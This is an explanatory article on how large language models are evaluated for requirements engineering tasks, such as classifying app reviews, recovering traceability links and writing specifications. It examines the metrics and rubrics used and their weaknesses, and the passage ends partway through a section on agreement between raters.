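# Evaluating large language models for requirements engineering: performance, reliability and the need for consistent benchmarks

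## What is requirements engineering, and what are language models asked to do in it?

Requirements engineering is the work of finding out what a software system must do, writing it down, checking it, and keeping track of it as the system changes. A requirement is a statement of something the system must do or a quality it must have. Stakeholders are the people with an interest in the system, such as the customers who pay for it, the users and the developers. In *Requirements Engineering*, a 2000 survey of the field, Nuseibeh and Easterbrook start from the idea that software succeeds to the degree that it serves its purpose, and describe requirements engineering as the process of discovering that purpose.

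Most requirements are sentences in ordinary language. A commercial aircraft may have tens or even hundreds of thousands of them, according to *Challenges in applying large language models to requirements engineering tasks* (Norheim, Rebentisch and colleagues, 2024). Experts have to read, sort, compare and link them by hand, so there is interest in using large language models for this work. These models are neural networks that learn from huge collections of text and then produce text in reply to a written instruction, called a prompt.

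### One app review, step by step

*From Online User Feedback to Requirements* (Mallya, Ferrari and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a mobile app review that reads "add dark mode" to show what a language model might do with such a comment. *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering* (Dąbrowski, Mallya and colleagues, 2026) extends the example.

A popular app can receive thousands of reviews after a new release, and only some contain anything a developer could act on. So the team first classifies them to find the useful ones. "Add dark mode" is a feature request, "app crashes on login" is a bug report, and general praise goes under "other".

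Comments can also be sorted by the kind of requirement behind them. A functional requirement describes something the system does, such as offering a dark mode. A non-functional requirement (NFR) describes a quality such as speed, security or ease of use; a complaint that the app takes too long to open points to one. The two kinds can overlap, since people often want a dark mode for comfort, which is a matter of usability. NFRs are also harder to specify. Burkin (2023), in *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering*, points out that stakeholders tend to ask for "fast" or "secure" without saying how fast or how secure, and that most qualities other than performance have no agreed measure.

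Next, an analyst rewrites the review as a requirement: "The system shall provide a dark mode option." This sentence goes into the specification, the document that sets out a system's requirements in an agreed structure. Customers and developers base their agreement on it, and testers check the finished system against it. According to IEEE 830, an older industry standard, a good specification should be correct, unambiguous, complete, consistent, ranked by importance, verifiable, modifiable and traceable. The dark-mode sentence fails to meet some of these criteria. It leaves open whether dark mode covers every screen and whether the app should follow the phone's own setting, so two developers could build different things and both meet the requirement.

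A specification also rests on assumptions that are easy to leave out. Burkin's example, which comes from the textbook literature, is a train whose doors must stay shut while it moves. The software cannot observe the movement itself. It receives a speed reading, and keeps the doors shut whenever that reading is above zero. Burkin writes the relation as

SofReq, Asm, Dom ⊨ SysReq

The software requirement (SofReq), the assumptions about sensors and door motors (Asm) and the facts of the domain (Dom) together guarantee the requirement on the whole system (SysReq). If the sensor fails, the doors can open at speed even though the software meets its own requirement.

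Many teams write user stories instead of, or alongside, formal requirements. A user story states a role, a wish and a reason. Dąbrowski and colleagues give roughly this example: as a user, I want a dark mode, so that I can use the app comfortably in low light. The review behind this story never mentioned low light. The reviewer may have wanted to save battery or avoid headaches, and each reason might lead to a slightly different feature. Because the template includes a reason, the person or model filling it in has to supply one even when the review doesn't. Similar requests also need to be combined, since a hundred people asking for dark mode should yield one story. *From Reviews to Requirements* (2026) tested three models on turning reviews into user stories and found that they often wrote overlapping stories from similar reviews.

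The reliable way to learn the reason is to ask. Elicitation means finding out what stakeholders need, often through interviews but also through workshops, surveys and observation. Nuseibeh and Easterbrook prefer "elicitation" to "capture" because "capture" suggests that requirements are already there to be collected by anyone who asks the right questions. Experts in particular know many things that they cannot easily put into words, so what they tell an analyst may not match what they do.

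Finally, a developer opens an issue, an entry in the project's task tracker, to build the dark mode. Someone records that the issue implements the requirement and that the requirement came from the review. Each of these connections is a traceability link. Links can also run to tests, code, or the chat thread where the developers argued about colours. A year later, a programmer who wonders why the app has two colour palettes can follow the links back.

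### What a mistake costs

The damage from a mistake depends on where in this chain it happens. If the team files the review under "other", the request disappears and probably nobody notices. If the analyst adds that dark mode must switch on at sunset, developers build and testers test something no user asked for. If a link is missing, it does no harm until somebody needs it.

*Grand Challenges of Traceability* (2017) describes a controlled experiment on whether traceability links help programmers. In it, 71 people carried out real programming tasks on two projects they had not written, half of the tasks with links and half without. With links, they worked 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions.

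For errors in the requirements themselves, the usual claim is that the price climbs steeply with time, up to a hundredfold once the software is in customers' hands. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, went looking for the data behind this. Nearly every citation led back to one textbook and its related works, and the textbook's curve came from large systems of the 1970s. They then examined 171 projects from 2006 to 2014 whose developers had logged their working time by the minute. For defects that arose in the requirements phase, the time per fix looked like this:

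| Where the team fixed the defect | Median minutes | 90th percentile, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements review | 13 | 42 |
| Design review | 10 | 34 |
| Code inspection | 13 | 45 |
| Unit test | 10 | 40 |
| Integration test | 33 | 95 |
| System test | 24 | 126 |

The late tests do appear to have longer times, by a factor of two or three. But the times vary so much within each row that the differences between rows are not statistically reliable, and none is close to a factor of a hundred. The data are also limited, because all the projects used the same development process, most were small and short, and the records stop before delivery, which is where the hundredfold claim mainly applies. Menzies and colleagues reply that the older studies also reported a steep rise well before delivery. Burkin thinks the increase depends on the process and the kind of system, and is probably worst once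 an error has reached the architecture, contracts or live data. That seems about right, and it means that nobody can convert a model's error rate into a financial cost by multiplying it by a standard factor.

It is less controversial that requirements cause problems in practice. *Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering* (Méndez Fernández, Wagner et al., 2016) analysed problems reported by 228 companies in ten countries. Incomplete or hidden requirements, poor communication with the customer and changing goals were among the most frequent. A model that works only from existing documents is poorly suited to help with incomplete or hidden requirements, because the missing information is not in the text.

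### How researchers put a language model to work

A model's parameters are the numerical weights that training adjusts. The number of parameters roughly indicates the model's capacity and the hardware it needs. The small models in this literature have roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters and run on a local machine. DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion, and OpenAI does not disclose the figure for GPT-5.5. Frontier models, the most capable of their time, usually run on the provider's servers, so a company that uses one usually has to send its requirements to an outside firm.

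The context window is the amount of text a model can process at once, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Older small models have windows of about 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, while Dąbrowski and colleagues list 128,000 for both GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-R1. The difference is irrelevant for a three-word review but decisive when a model has to search months of developer chat for messages about one feature.

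Temperature controls how random a model's output is. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A high temperature makes it choose less likely tokens more often. At zero, it always chooses the most probable token, so in principle the same prompt gives the same answer.

The two main ways to fit a general model to a task such as sorting reviews are fine-tuning and prompting. Fine-tuning continues the training on labelled examples and changes the model's parameters. Norheim and colleagues describe how each more specialised stage of training needs less text. BERT, a Google model from 2018, learned from about a billion words of general text. A later version for scientific writing needed roughly a hundred million more, and a version for requirements about ten thousand. The last stage may need only a hundred or so labelled sentences, but experts have to label them.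 Prompting leaves the parameters unchanged and puts all the information about the task in the instruction. It needs little or no labelled data, and one model can serve for many tasks.

Dąbrowski and colleagues distinguish five prompting strategies, shown here on the running example:

| Strategy | What the prompt contains | On the dark-mode review |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Only the instruction | Label this review as a feature request, a bug report or other. |
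| Few-shot | The instruction and some worked examples | The same, after two or three reviews with their correct labels |
| Chain-of-thought | A request to reason before answering | Work out what the user wants changed, then give the label. |
| Role-based | A professional role | Answer as a requirements analyst and turn this review into a requirement. |
| Constraint-based | Rules or a template for the output | Write one testable requirement and leave out how to build it. |

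The name of a prompting strategy doesn't fully specify the prompt. Two researchers can both report "few-shot" results while using different examples, a different number of them and different wording. A prompt can also combine strategies.

### What the research has covered

In *Large Language Models (LLMs) for Requirements Engineering (RE)*, Zadenoori, Dąbrowski and colleagues (2025) reviewed 74 studies of models that generate text, excluding BERT and its relatives. Of these, 22 were from 2023, 52 were from 2024 and none were earlier. The most common tasks were elicitation and validation (checking that requirements reflect what stakeholders want), with 15 studies each. Eleven studies covered the use of requirements in later work such as writing tests or code, nine covered building models such as diagrams, eight covered classification, five covered tracing and four covered writing requirements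 documents. Before language models, research on automatic text processing for requirements had concentrated on classification and finding defects, so attention has shifted towards tasks that machines could previously hardly attempt.

The choice of models was much narrower. OpenAI's GPT family appeared in 57 of the 74 studies (77%), Meta's Llama family in nine, and the median study tested a single model. Zero-shot prompting was the most common approach, used in 28 studies (38%), followed by few-shot prompting in 19 (26%) and step-by-step reasoning in 16 (22%). In 24 studies, the researchers did not say how they arrived at their prompts. Fifty-six of the 74 studies were laboratory experiments, and no study introduced a model into a working company and measured what changed.

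Zadenoori and colleagues call their review preliminary. One author extracted the data without a systematic cross-check, and some percentages in the introduction differ from those in the tables. The figures here come from the tables. A second review, *Generative AI for Requirements Engineering* (Cheng, Husen and colleagues, 2024), supports the broad picture. It covered 105 articles from 2019 to 2024. GPT models appeared in 67.3% of them, and 52.4% raised reproducibility as a concern.

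Most studies test one model on one task, so it is hard to tell whether a finding about classification also holds for, say, tracing. Dąbrowski and colleagues tried to cover several tasks in one evaluation, published in August 2026. It extends the October 2025 paper by Mallya and colleagues, which became its Study I. In that study, five small models (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral, Gemma 2 and Phi-3 Mini) classified app reviews by type of request and by type of NFR, and wrote specifications from them. Study II is new and grew out of a research visit to Huawei. It tested GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-R1 on two traceability tasks from the open-source project behind the programming language Rust. The models had to find the developer chat messages that relate to a project goal or to the issue that tracks it, and explain each link. The two studies share no task, model or dataset, so a gap between their scores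 cannot by itself show that frontier models do requirements work better than small ones. Their procedures also differ. In Study I, the researchers set the temperature to zero and ran each model three times per task, with three of the five prompting strategies for classification and all five for specifications. In Study II, they used only zero-shot and chain-of-thought prompts, through the providers' own interfaces, and ran each of the 72 combinations of model, prompt, document type and topic once.

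## How are classification and traceability answers scored?

When a model labels an app review or proposes a traceability link, researchers can mark the answer right or wrong, usually by comparing it with a reference label, the answer that human annotators gave for the same item. They can combine these marks into one score in several ways, and the choice can determine which model scores higher.

### Precision, recall and F-beta

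Suppose a project has 1,000 requirements, 100 of which concern security, and a model has to find those 100. The ones it flags correctly are true positives (TP). The ones it misses are false negatives (FN), and other requirements that it flags by mistake are false positives (FP), or false alarms. Precision is the share of the model's flags that are right, and recall is the share of the true cases that it finds:

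P = TP / (TP + FP)

R = TP / (TP + FN)

Plain accuracy, the share of all 1,000 answers that are right, is of little use here, because a model that flags nothing would score 90%. Precision and recall are also easy to push to 1 separately: flag everything and recall is perfect, flag one obvious case and precision is. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is harder to cheat because it stays close to the lower value:

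F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 weights precision and recall equally. The general version, F-beta, has a setting β that shifts the weight:

Fβ = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

The effect of β is easier to see with the counts written in:

Fβ = (1 + β²)TP / ((1 + β²)TP + FP + β²FN)

One missed item costs as much as β² false alarms. That makes 4 false alarms at β = 2 and 25 at β = 5, while a β below 1 makes false alarms the more expensive mistake. Here are two imaginary models on the security task, along with a program that simply flags everything:

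| | Flagged | Right | Missed | P | R | F1 | F2 | F5 | F10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 81 | 19 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Model B | 180 | 96 | 4 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Flag everything | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.92 |

Model A scores much higher on F1, Model B scores much higher on F5, and they are level on F2, a common choice in tracing research. Each model's answers are the same in every column, so which model is "better" depends on how much a miss matters.

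### How much should a missed item count?

In *Evaluation of Tools for Hairy Requirements Engineering and Software Engineering Tasks*, Berry bases that judgement on working time. "Hairy" is Berry's word for tasks that people can do easily on a page or two but not on the documents of a large system, such as finding every ambiguity or every traceability link. For these tasks, β should be the time a person needs to find one true item by hand, divided by the time needed to reject one false alarm. If finding a link takes 15 minutes and rejecting a false one takes one minute, β is 15. From published data, Berry estimates a β of about 10 for finding bug reports in app reviews, 9 for feature requests, and close to 1 for picking out reviews that only give a rating, so F1 does suit some tasks. Berry suspects that many researchers use it for the others out of habit, because the measures come from search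 engines, where a user wants one good page quickly and doesn't need the rest.

A newer article gives the argument a more useful form. Berry (2026), in *Who's Afraid of the Big Bad Imprecision?*, points out that people who check a tool's output don't experience its precision. They experience the length of the list. If λ is the share of true items in the input, then the list, as a share of the input, is

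s = λ × R / P

Model B's list would contain 18% of the requirements (0.1 × 0.96 / 0.53). When fewer items are relevant, precision can be lower before the list becomes too long to check. If 1% of items are relevant and the team is willing to check 20% of the input, a tool that finds every relevant item can have a precision as low as 5%.

The security example shows why this is persuasive. Moving from Model A to Model B gives the team 90 more flags to check and finds 15 more security requirements, or one for every six extra checks. If the team stays with Model A and still needs the 19 requirements it missed, they have to read the 910 it didn't flag, or about 48 for each one they find. If missing a security requirement is unacceptable, Model B saves a lot of work despite its F1 of 0.69.

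Turning this into a value for β is harder. For tracing, Berry first calculated 73.6 from an evaluation by Merten and colleagues, then noted that this was four times too large and corrected it to 18.4. The correction changes which tools rank higher. One search method in that evaluation found every link with a precision of only 0.02, while earlier tools had a recall of about 0.9 and a precision between 0.1 and 0.2. The method that found every link scores 0.99 against 0.90 for the earlier tools when β is 73, but 0.87 against 0.88 to 0.89 when β is 18.4.

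Large values of β also reward flagging everything, which F1 was supposed to prevent. In the 2026 article, Berry suggests 1/λ as a rough estimate of β, on the assumption that checking a flagged item takes as long as examining an unflagged one. For the security task, this gives β = 10, and a program that flags everything then scores 0.92, well above Model A. Berry has come to doubt that β should be squared in the formula, and these figures support that doubt. With β in place of β², flagging everything scores 0.55, Model A 0.82 and Model B 0.89, a much more sensible ranking.

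Abdeen, Unterkalmsteiner and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models to Support Multi-Label Classification of Industrial Data*, used Berry's method to set β for a task where true answers are extremely rare. The task was to label 377 industrial requirements from lists of 250 to 1,183 classes. The method gave values of β between 189 and 617, and they used 189 throughout. On one list, their best model had a precision of 0.07, a recall of 0.83 and an F1 of 0.12, while its F189 was 0.83, the same as its recall. A classifier that proposed every class for every requirement would have had an F189 of about 0.99. Abdeen and colleagues avoided that problem by having every model propose exactly 15 labels per requirement, which made recall a fair comparison but meant that F189 added nothing to it.

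Precision also matters for practical reasons. *Requirements Smells* are signs of poor wording in a requirement, such as vague comparatives, and *Rapid quality assurance with Requirements Smells* (2016) tested a tool that detects them. For some smells, more than half of the tool's findings were false alarms. An inspector who checks those has less time to read the document itself, which might reveal worse problems, so precision could be the more important measure. People may also stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025), which is about software tests, treats low precision as the greater danger for this reason and proposes a minimum of 0.8, or one false alarm for every four real catches. Berry would reply that the alternative is to search the whole input by hand. That argument holds for a safety-critical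 system where somebody will do the search. In an ordinary project, often nobody will, and a tool with moderate recall that engineers keep using is then more useful than one with higher recall that they switch off.

Sometimes no person checks the output. Berry criticises Hey, Keim and Corallo for choosing F1 in a study of link recovery, and quotes their reason, which is that the next step filters out irrelevant parts of requirements and both kinds of mistake harm it equally. Berry takes the filtering to mean a person removing false positives, but the quoted passage reads more naturally as describing an automatic step. If so, checking time doesn't matter and equal weighting is reasonable. *ReqSeek* (2026) weights F-beta towards precision, citing Berry's principle that the measure should fit the task. It collects requirements from documents into a large dataset, where a false positive contaminates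 the data but a miss only makes the dataset slightly smaller.

Recent practice is mixed. In Study I, Dąbrowski and colleagues used F1 for classifying app reviews and acknowledged that it may not suit every task. Tracing researchers more often use F2. *Automating Requirements Traceability* (2018) gives the usual reason, that a wrong link is much quicker to spot than a missing one. Hardly anybody measures how long either takes on their own data, so the 2 in F2 is also a convention, although weighting recall above precision does suit tracing.

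### Averages over several classes

When there are more than two classes, researchers calculate precision, recall and F1 for each class, then average each metric across the classes. A macro average is the plain mean, so every class counts equally, regardless of size. A weighted average counts each class in proportion to the number of items in it.

Weighted and macro F1 can differ a good deal on the same answers. Wang, Zhang and Sabetzadeh (2024) trained models to separate requirements from other sentences in technical documents in *Automated Requirements Demarcation using Large Language Models*. On a dataset of 99 requirements and 280 other sentences, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 reached a weighted F1 of 0.70 and a macro F1 of 0.60. The weighted figure is higher because the model did better on non-requirements, which are the larger class but not the one users want to find. The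 model's accuracy was 0.71, lower than the 0.74 a program would get by labelling every sentence a non-requirement. On a larger dataset with nearly equal classes, Llama 2 scored 0.90 on both F1 averages.

Macro averages have the opposite weakness, because a tiny class can change them a lot. PROMISE, a widely used set of labelled requirements, sorts non-functional requirements into eleven types, one of which contains a single requirement. Suppose a model scores an F1 of 0.80 on each of the other ten. Its macro F1 is 0.82 if it classifies the lone requirement correctly and assigns no others to that type, but 0.73 if it gets that requirement wrong. One requirement therefore produces a nine-point gap that would look like a real difference between two models. A weighted average over a few hundred requirements would barely change. Dropping the rare types avoids the problem, but the resulting macro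 averages are not comparable with those that include them.

### Scoring ranked lists: the Rust study

In Study II, the models had to return the five chat messages or discussion fragments most relevant to each goal or issue, ranked best first. The material came from nine Rust project goals from 2024 to 2026, such as Linux kernel support and a faster compiler. The chats about these goals contain 80,642 messages in total, with 384 to 39,343 per goal.

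Dąbrowski and colleagues scored the lists with two measures from information retrieval. Precision@5 is the share of the five returned links that are valid. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG@5) measures the order. Each valid link earns credit according to its rank i:

DCG@5 = the sum over ranks 1 to 5 of rel(i) / log₂(i + 1)

Here rel(i) is 1 for a valid link and 0 for an invalid one. A valid link in first place adds 1 to the DCG, and valid links in the next four places add 0.63, 0.50, 0.43 and 0.39. Dividing the DCG by that of an ideal list gives NDCG, which ranges from 0 to 1.

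These are the results of the 72 single executions, all from 2026:

| Model and prompt | Goal to chat: P@5 | NDCG@5 | Issue to chat: P@5 | NDCG@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, zero-shot | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.5, chain-of-thought | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| DeepSeek-R1, zero-shot | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek-R1, chain-of-thought | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.89 |

The NDCG scores are much higher than the precision scores because of how the "ideal" list is defined. If the first three links in a list of five are valid and the last two are wrong, the DCG is 1 + 0.63 + 0.50 = 2.13. If the ideal list is the same five links in their best order, its DCG is also 2.13 and the NDCG is a perfect 1. If the ideal list has five valid links, its DCG is 2.95 and the NDCG is only 0.72. The reported scores suggest the first definition, because under the second, a Precision@5 of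 0.64 could not go with an average NDCG above about 0.75, and the table has 0.94. An NDCG near 1 therefore means that the valid links came before the invalid ones, even if most of the links were invalid. Precision@5 measures the share of links that were valid.

Issues were mostly easier than goals, which makes sense because issues list the concrete tasks that developers discuss in the chat, while goals describe aims. DeepSeek-R1 with chain-of-thought prompting was the exception, scoring 0.62 for issues and 0.73 for goals.

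Each precision figure is based on 45 links, five for each of nine cases. A score of 0.73 means that 33 of the 45 links were valid, and the usual 95% interval for that proportion runs from roughly 0.59 to 0.84. GPT-5.5's improvement on goals from 0.64 to 0.73 amounts to four links. For the same prompt and kind of link, the two models' intervals overlap everywhere in the table except for chain-of-thought on issues, where GPT-5.5 had 41 valid links and DeepSeek-R1 had 28.

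Even these intervals are too narrow, because they treat the 45 links as independent. The five links from each case share a goal, a chat and a single model run, so misunderstanding the goal can make all five wrong. If the links in each case were always all right or all wrong together, 45 links would carry no more information than nine. Both models worked on the same nine cases, so comparing them case by case could be more precise than the averages suggest, but this would require the separate scores for each case. Variation between repeated runs would add further uncertainty, which a single execution cannot show. The human judgements were less of a problem. A second author checked a random 10% of the cases, and agreement on whether links were valid reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

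Dąbrowski and colleagues could not report recall, because nobody knows how many valid links the chats contain. Finding out would require reading all 80,642 messages. The annotators whose work Berry used to estimate β needed about 15 seconds per comparison. At that pace, comparing each message once would take more than 300 hours, and twice that for goals and issues separately. Even if the number of valid links were known, a list of five could not give high recall for a goal with fifty relevant messages. For the largest chat, the models' context windows of 128,000 tokens have room for only about three tokens per message, so some selection must have taken place before a model ranked the messages. Precision@5 does not account for valid links that this selection discarded.

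This matters more when a team wants to know everything a change will affect, because it needs the links that Study II could not count. A programmer who wants to know why the team made a decision may be satisfied with one good message.

### Evaluations with complete reference answers

Recall can be measured once people have recorded all the links in a project, or at least all those they could find. Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches*, used three systems with such records: eTour (tourism), iTrust (healthcare) and Dronology (aerospace). For each requirement, a model had to name the code files that implement it. The task is hard because only 1% to 5% of the possible requirement-file pairs are true links.

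Most earlier tools work in two steps. LiSSA, the one in this comparison, first calculates how similar the text of each file is to the requirement and keeps the top 20. Then it asks a language model about each of those pairs. LiSSA never checks files outside the top 20, so its recall can't exceed the share of true links that the similarity step keeps. That share was 80.5% on eTour, 53.1% on iTrust and 44.8% on Dronology. One eTour use case describes a tourist leaving feedback on a site. The reference links connect it to six files, but the older tools find only the two whose vocabulary resembles the description.

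Banerjee and colleagues also changed the language model inside LiSSA from GPT-4o to GPT-5 (the August 2025 version). GPT-5 accepted fewer links, so average precision rose from 0.28 to 0.44 and average recall fell from 0.51 to 0.42. Their F2 fell from 0.435 to 0.415, but F1, calculated from the same results, rose from about 0.36 to 0.41. Whether the newer model improved the tool therefore depends on how much weight missed links are given.

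Their own tools skip the similarity step and give GPT-5 the entire code. Tracer asks once. Corrector adds a critic that looks for wrong links and a further agent that revises the list. Debater has one agent argue for links and another against them, and a third decides. Some runs used a cautious prompt, and others told the model to "prefer false positives over false negatives". The figures are averages over the three systems, and the last column is the share of all possible pairs that a person would have to check:

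| Tool (all with GPT-5) | Prompt | P | R | F2 | Pairs to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiSSA | Cautious | 0.436 | 0.423 | 0.415 | 2.7% |
| LiSSA | Recall first | 0.302 | 0.551 | 0.466 | not given |
| Tracer | Cautious | 0.435 | 0.504 | 0.468 | 3.1% |
| Tracer | Recall first | 0.178 | 0.809 | 0.463 | 12.8% |
| Corrector | Recall first | 0.269 | 0.665 | 0.494 | 6.9% |
| Debater | Cautious | 0.358 | 0.602 | 0.508 | 4.5% |
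| Debater | Recall first | 0.245 | 0.710 | 0.495 | 8.0% |

The abstract compares Tracer with the recall-first prompt against LiSSA with the cautious one, and reports a gain in recall of 38.6 percentage points. Part of that gain comes from the prompt, since it falls to about 26 points when both tools get the recall-first prompt. That is still large, but the F2 scores are then practically equal. The abstract also presents Debater with the recall-first prompt as the best balance, although the cautious prompt gives it a slightly higher F2. Differences this small between averages of three systems shouldn't count for much. Debater with the cautious prompt has the highest F2 on eTour, Tracer with the cautious prompt on iTrust, and Tracer with the recall-first prompt on Dronology.

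The last column is more informative than F2 for a team that has to choose. On iTrust, Tracer with the recall-first prompt has a precision of only 0.12, but checking 2,119 of the 29,606 possible pairs yields 245 of the 286 true links. This illustrates Berry's argument with real data. The example depends on the reference links being correct, and *Automating Requirements Traceability* acknowledges that the wider requirements community views such links in tracing research with suspicion.

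For some tasks, software can determine the reference answers. In *Exploring LLMs for Verifying Technical System Specifications Against Requirements*, Reinpold, Schieseck and colleagues (2024) wrote descriptions of workflows in an electricity grid and asked four models which requirements each workflow failed to meet. The researchers also expressed every workflow as a formal model and every requirement as a formal rule, so that software could determine the correct answer. A true positive is an unmet requirement that the model identifies. They varied the complexity, the number of requirements, the prompt and the writing style, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 1,944 evaluations. The best two models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now two years old, reached F1 scores of 0.92 and 0.94 respectively with five requirements per prompt, and 0.81 and 0.70 with twenty.

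Their results for complexity show that F1 can rise even as a model becomes less useful to an engineer who relies on it to catch violations. From the simplest workflows to the most complex, GPT-4o's precision rose from 0.76 to 0.93, but its recall fell from 0.87 to 0.81, so it missed a larger share of violations. Its F1 rose from 0.81 to 0.87, and Reinpold and colleagues conclude that the quality of its evaluations improves with complexity. Its F2 fell slightly, from 0.85 to 0.83.

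A third of the workflows met all their requirements. Recall is undefined for these workflows because there are no unmet requirements to find, so the formula divides by zero. The results table leaves their precision, recall and F1 cells empty. None of these three measures shows how often the model wrongly reports an unmet requirement, which is the useful figure for such workflows.

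## How is requirements text written by a model judged?

Researchers have to judge the quality of a specification because there is no single correct text to compare it with. Two good analysts who turn "add dark mode" into requirements may write quite different texts. One might use a single sentence and the other four, and both can be fine. A traceability link, by contrast, is either valid or not, even if people sometimes disagree about which.

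Researchers judge requirements text written by a model in three main ways. People can score the text against a rubric, which is a list of criteria with a scale for each. A program can measure how similar the text is to a reference specification written by a person. A second language model, known as an LLM judge, can also do the scoring. *Quality Evaluation of Software Functional Requirements Generated by LLMs* (Lourenço, Bezerra and Marques) examined 51 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found no settled practice. Ten papers used BLEU and eight used ROUGE, two measures of shared wording, while eight used questionnaires. Forty-two of the 51 (82%) pointed to a lack of standard metrics and methods.

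### Similarity to a reference text

Similarity takes the least effort to measure of the three. BLEU-1 is based on the share of generated words that also occur in the reference. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. BERTScore and Sentence-BERT compare numerical representations of meaning, so "night theme" can count as close to "dark mode".

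Tang, Li and Runkler (2026), in *Agent4RE*, used all three ways of judging on the same specifications, so the three can be compared directly. Agent4RE is a system of language-model agents that interview one another about a project and then write its specification. The researchers collected 50 specifications written by people, had annotators write a short project description for each, and asked eight models to produce a full specification from the description. Each model used five methods, two earlier ones and three versions of Agent4RE. Each of the 40 combinations of model and method has similarity scores, ratings from four LLM judges and ratings from three software engineers on a scale of 1 to 4.

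Similarity scores predicted the engineers' ratings poorly. The engineers gave their highest rating, 3.29, to GPT-5 working with human feedback, which had a Sentence-BERT score of 0.31. GPT-4o with the simplest method scored 0.41 on Sentence-BERT, but the engineers rated it only 1.81. Qwen3-8B, a small model that the engineers rated 2.48, had the highest ROUGE-L score of all 40 combinations. BERTScore hardly varied, ranging from 0.79 to 0.84.

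This is to be expected, because a short description leaves most details of a system open, and a model loses points for sensible choices that differ from the reference. Similarity to the reference can also rise for reasons unrelated to quality. The version of Agent4RE with human feedback scored best on most of these measures, but the people who gave the feedback had access to the reference specifications.

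### The rubric in Study I

In Study I, Dąbrowski and colleagues used a rubric to score specifications that models wrote from app reviews. They gave the same 90 reviews, half from each of their two labelled datasets, to five small models under five prompting strategies. Each model had to write a specification with an introduction, functional and non-functional requirements, and a glossary. One researcher then scored the specifications from 1 to 5 on five criteria. The structure score depends on how many of eight expected sections are present, and the completeness score on how well the specification covers the needs in the reviews. The fidelity score falls as the share of fabricated requirements rises. Repetition and padding lower the conciseness score, and vague wording lowers the clarity score.

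The table below averages the published scores over the five prompts. The results date from 2025 and the models are older.

| Model | Structure | Completeness | Fidelity | Conciseness | Clarity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Mistral | 3.2 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Gemma 2 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
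| Phi-3 Mini | 1.4 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| All 25 combinations | 2.7 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 3.2 |

Dąbrowski and colleagues report an overall mean of 3.1 and call the quality moderate. Their printed averages differ slightly from those in the last row. The largest difference is for completeness, where they print 4.0 but the 25 scores average 3.7. By either set of averages, the specifications were mostly clear and covered most of what the reviewers wanted, but they were wordy and included some requirements that nobody had asked for.

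Models with similar overall means can write very different texts. Phi-3 Mini averaged 3.1 and Llama 2 averaged 3.2, but Phi-3 Mini wrote short, relatively faithful texts that followed little of the template, while Llama 2's were clearer, wordier and followed it better. An analyst who plans to restructure the draft anyway might prefer Phi-3 Mini. Averaging the criteria also gives a missing glossary the same weight as an invented requirement, though few developers would consider them equally bad.

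The individual scores also vary little. Eleven of the 25 combinations, from three different models, have the same five scores (3, 4, 3, 2 and 4). Every combination without Phi-3 Mini has a fidelity score of 3. The prompts may have made little difference, or the scale may be too coarse to show one. All the published scores are whole numbers, so at least the structure scores must have been rounded. A specification with four of the eight sections should get 2.7 and one with five should get 3.3, but both become 3.

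Llama 3 with chain-of-thought prompting and Mistral with few-shot prompting had the highest mean score, 3.6. Each scored one point above the common pattern on both structure and clarity. This is weak evidence for choosing either, because there was only one rater and no statistical test.

The standard deviation (SD) in the table measures how close a model's scores on the five criteria are to each other, not how consistent the model is. Mallya and colleagues described Gemma 2's specifications as the weakest but "most consistent", with an SD of 0.4, and the 2026 paper repeats this. That SD comes from zero-shot scores of 2, 3, 3, 3 and 3. A specification that scored 1 on everything would have an SD of 0. When chain-of-thought prompting raised Llama 3's structure and clarity scores by a point each, its SD rose from 0.75 to 1.02, although no score had fallen. The published table does not include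 the spread across repeated runs, which researchers would need to assess a model's consistency, or the spread across raters, which they would need to assess the consistency of the scores.

### Measuring agreement between raters

A second rater would show how much the scores depend on who gives them. The plain share of matching answers is a poor measure of this, because two people who both answer "fine" nearly every time will agree often without reading anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

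κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of matching answers, and p_e is the share expected if each rater answered at random but kept the same overall proportions.

One of the two raters can be a model. Lubos, Felfernig and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging LLMs for the Quality Assurance of Software Requirements*, asked Llama 2, in its 70-billion-parameter version, whether each of ten requirements for a stopwatch app met each of nine quality criteria. People answered the same 90 questions, and the majority decided. These counts follow from the published totals:

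| | People: flawed | People: fine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: flawed | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Model: fine | 3 | 37 | 40 |
| Total | 28 | 62 | 90 |

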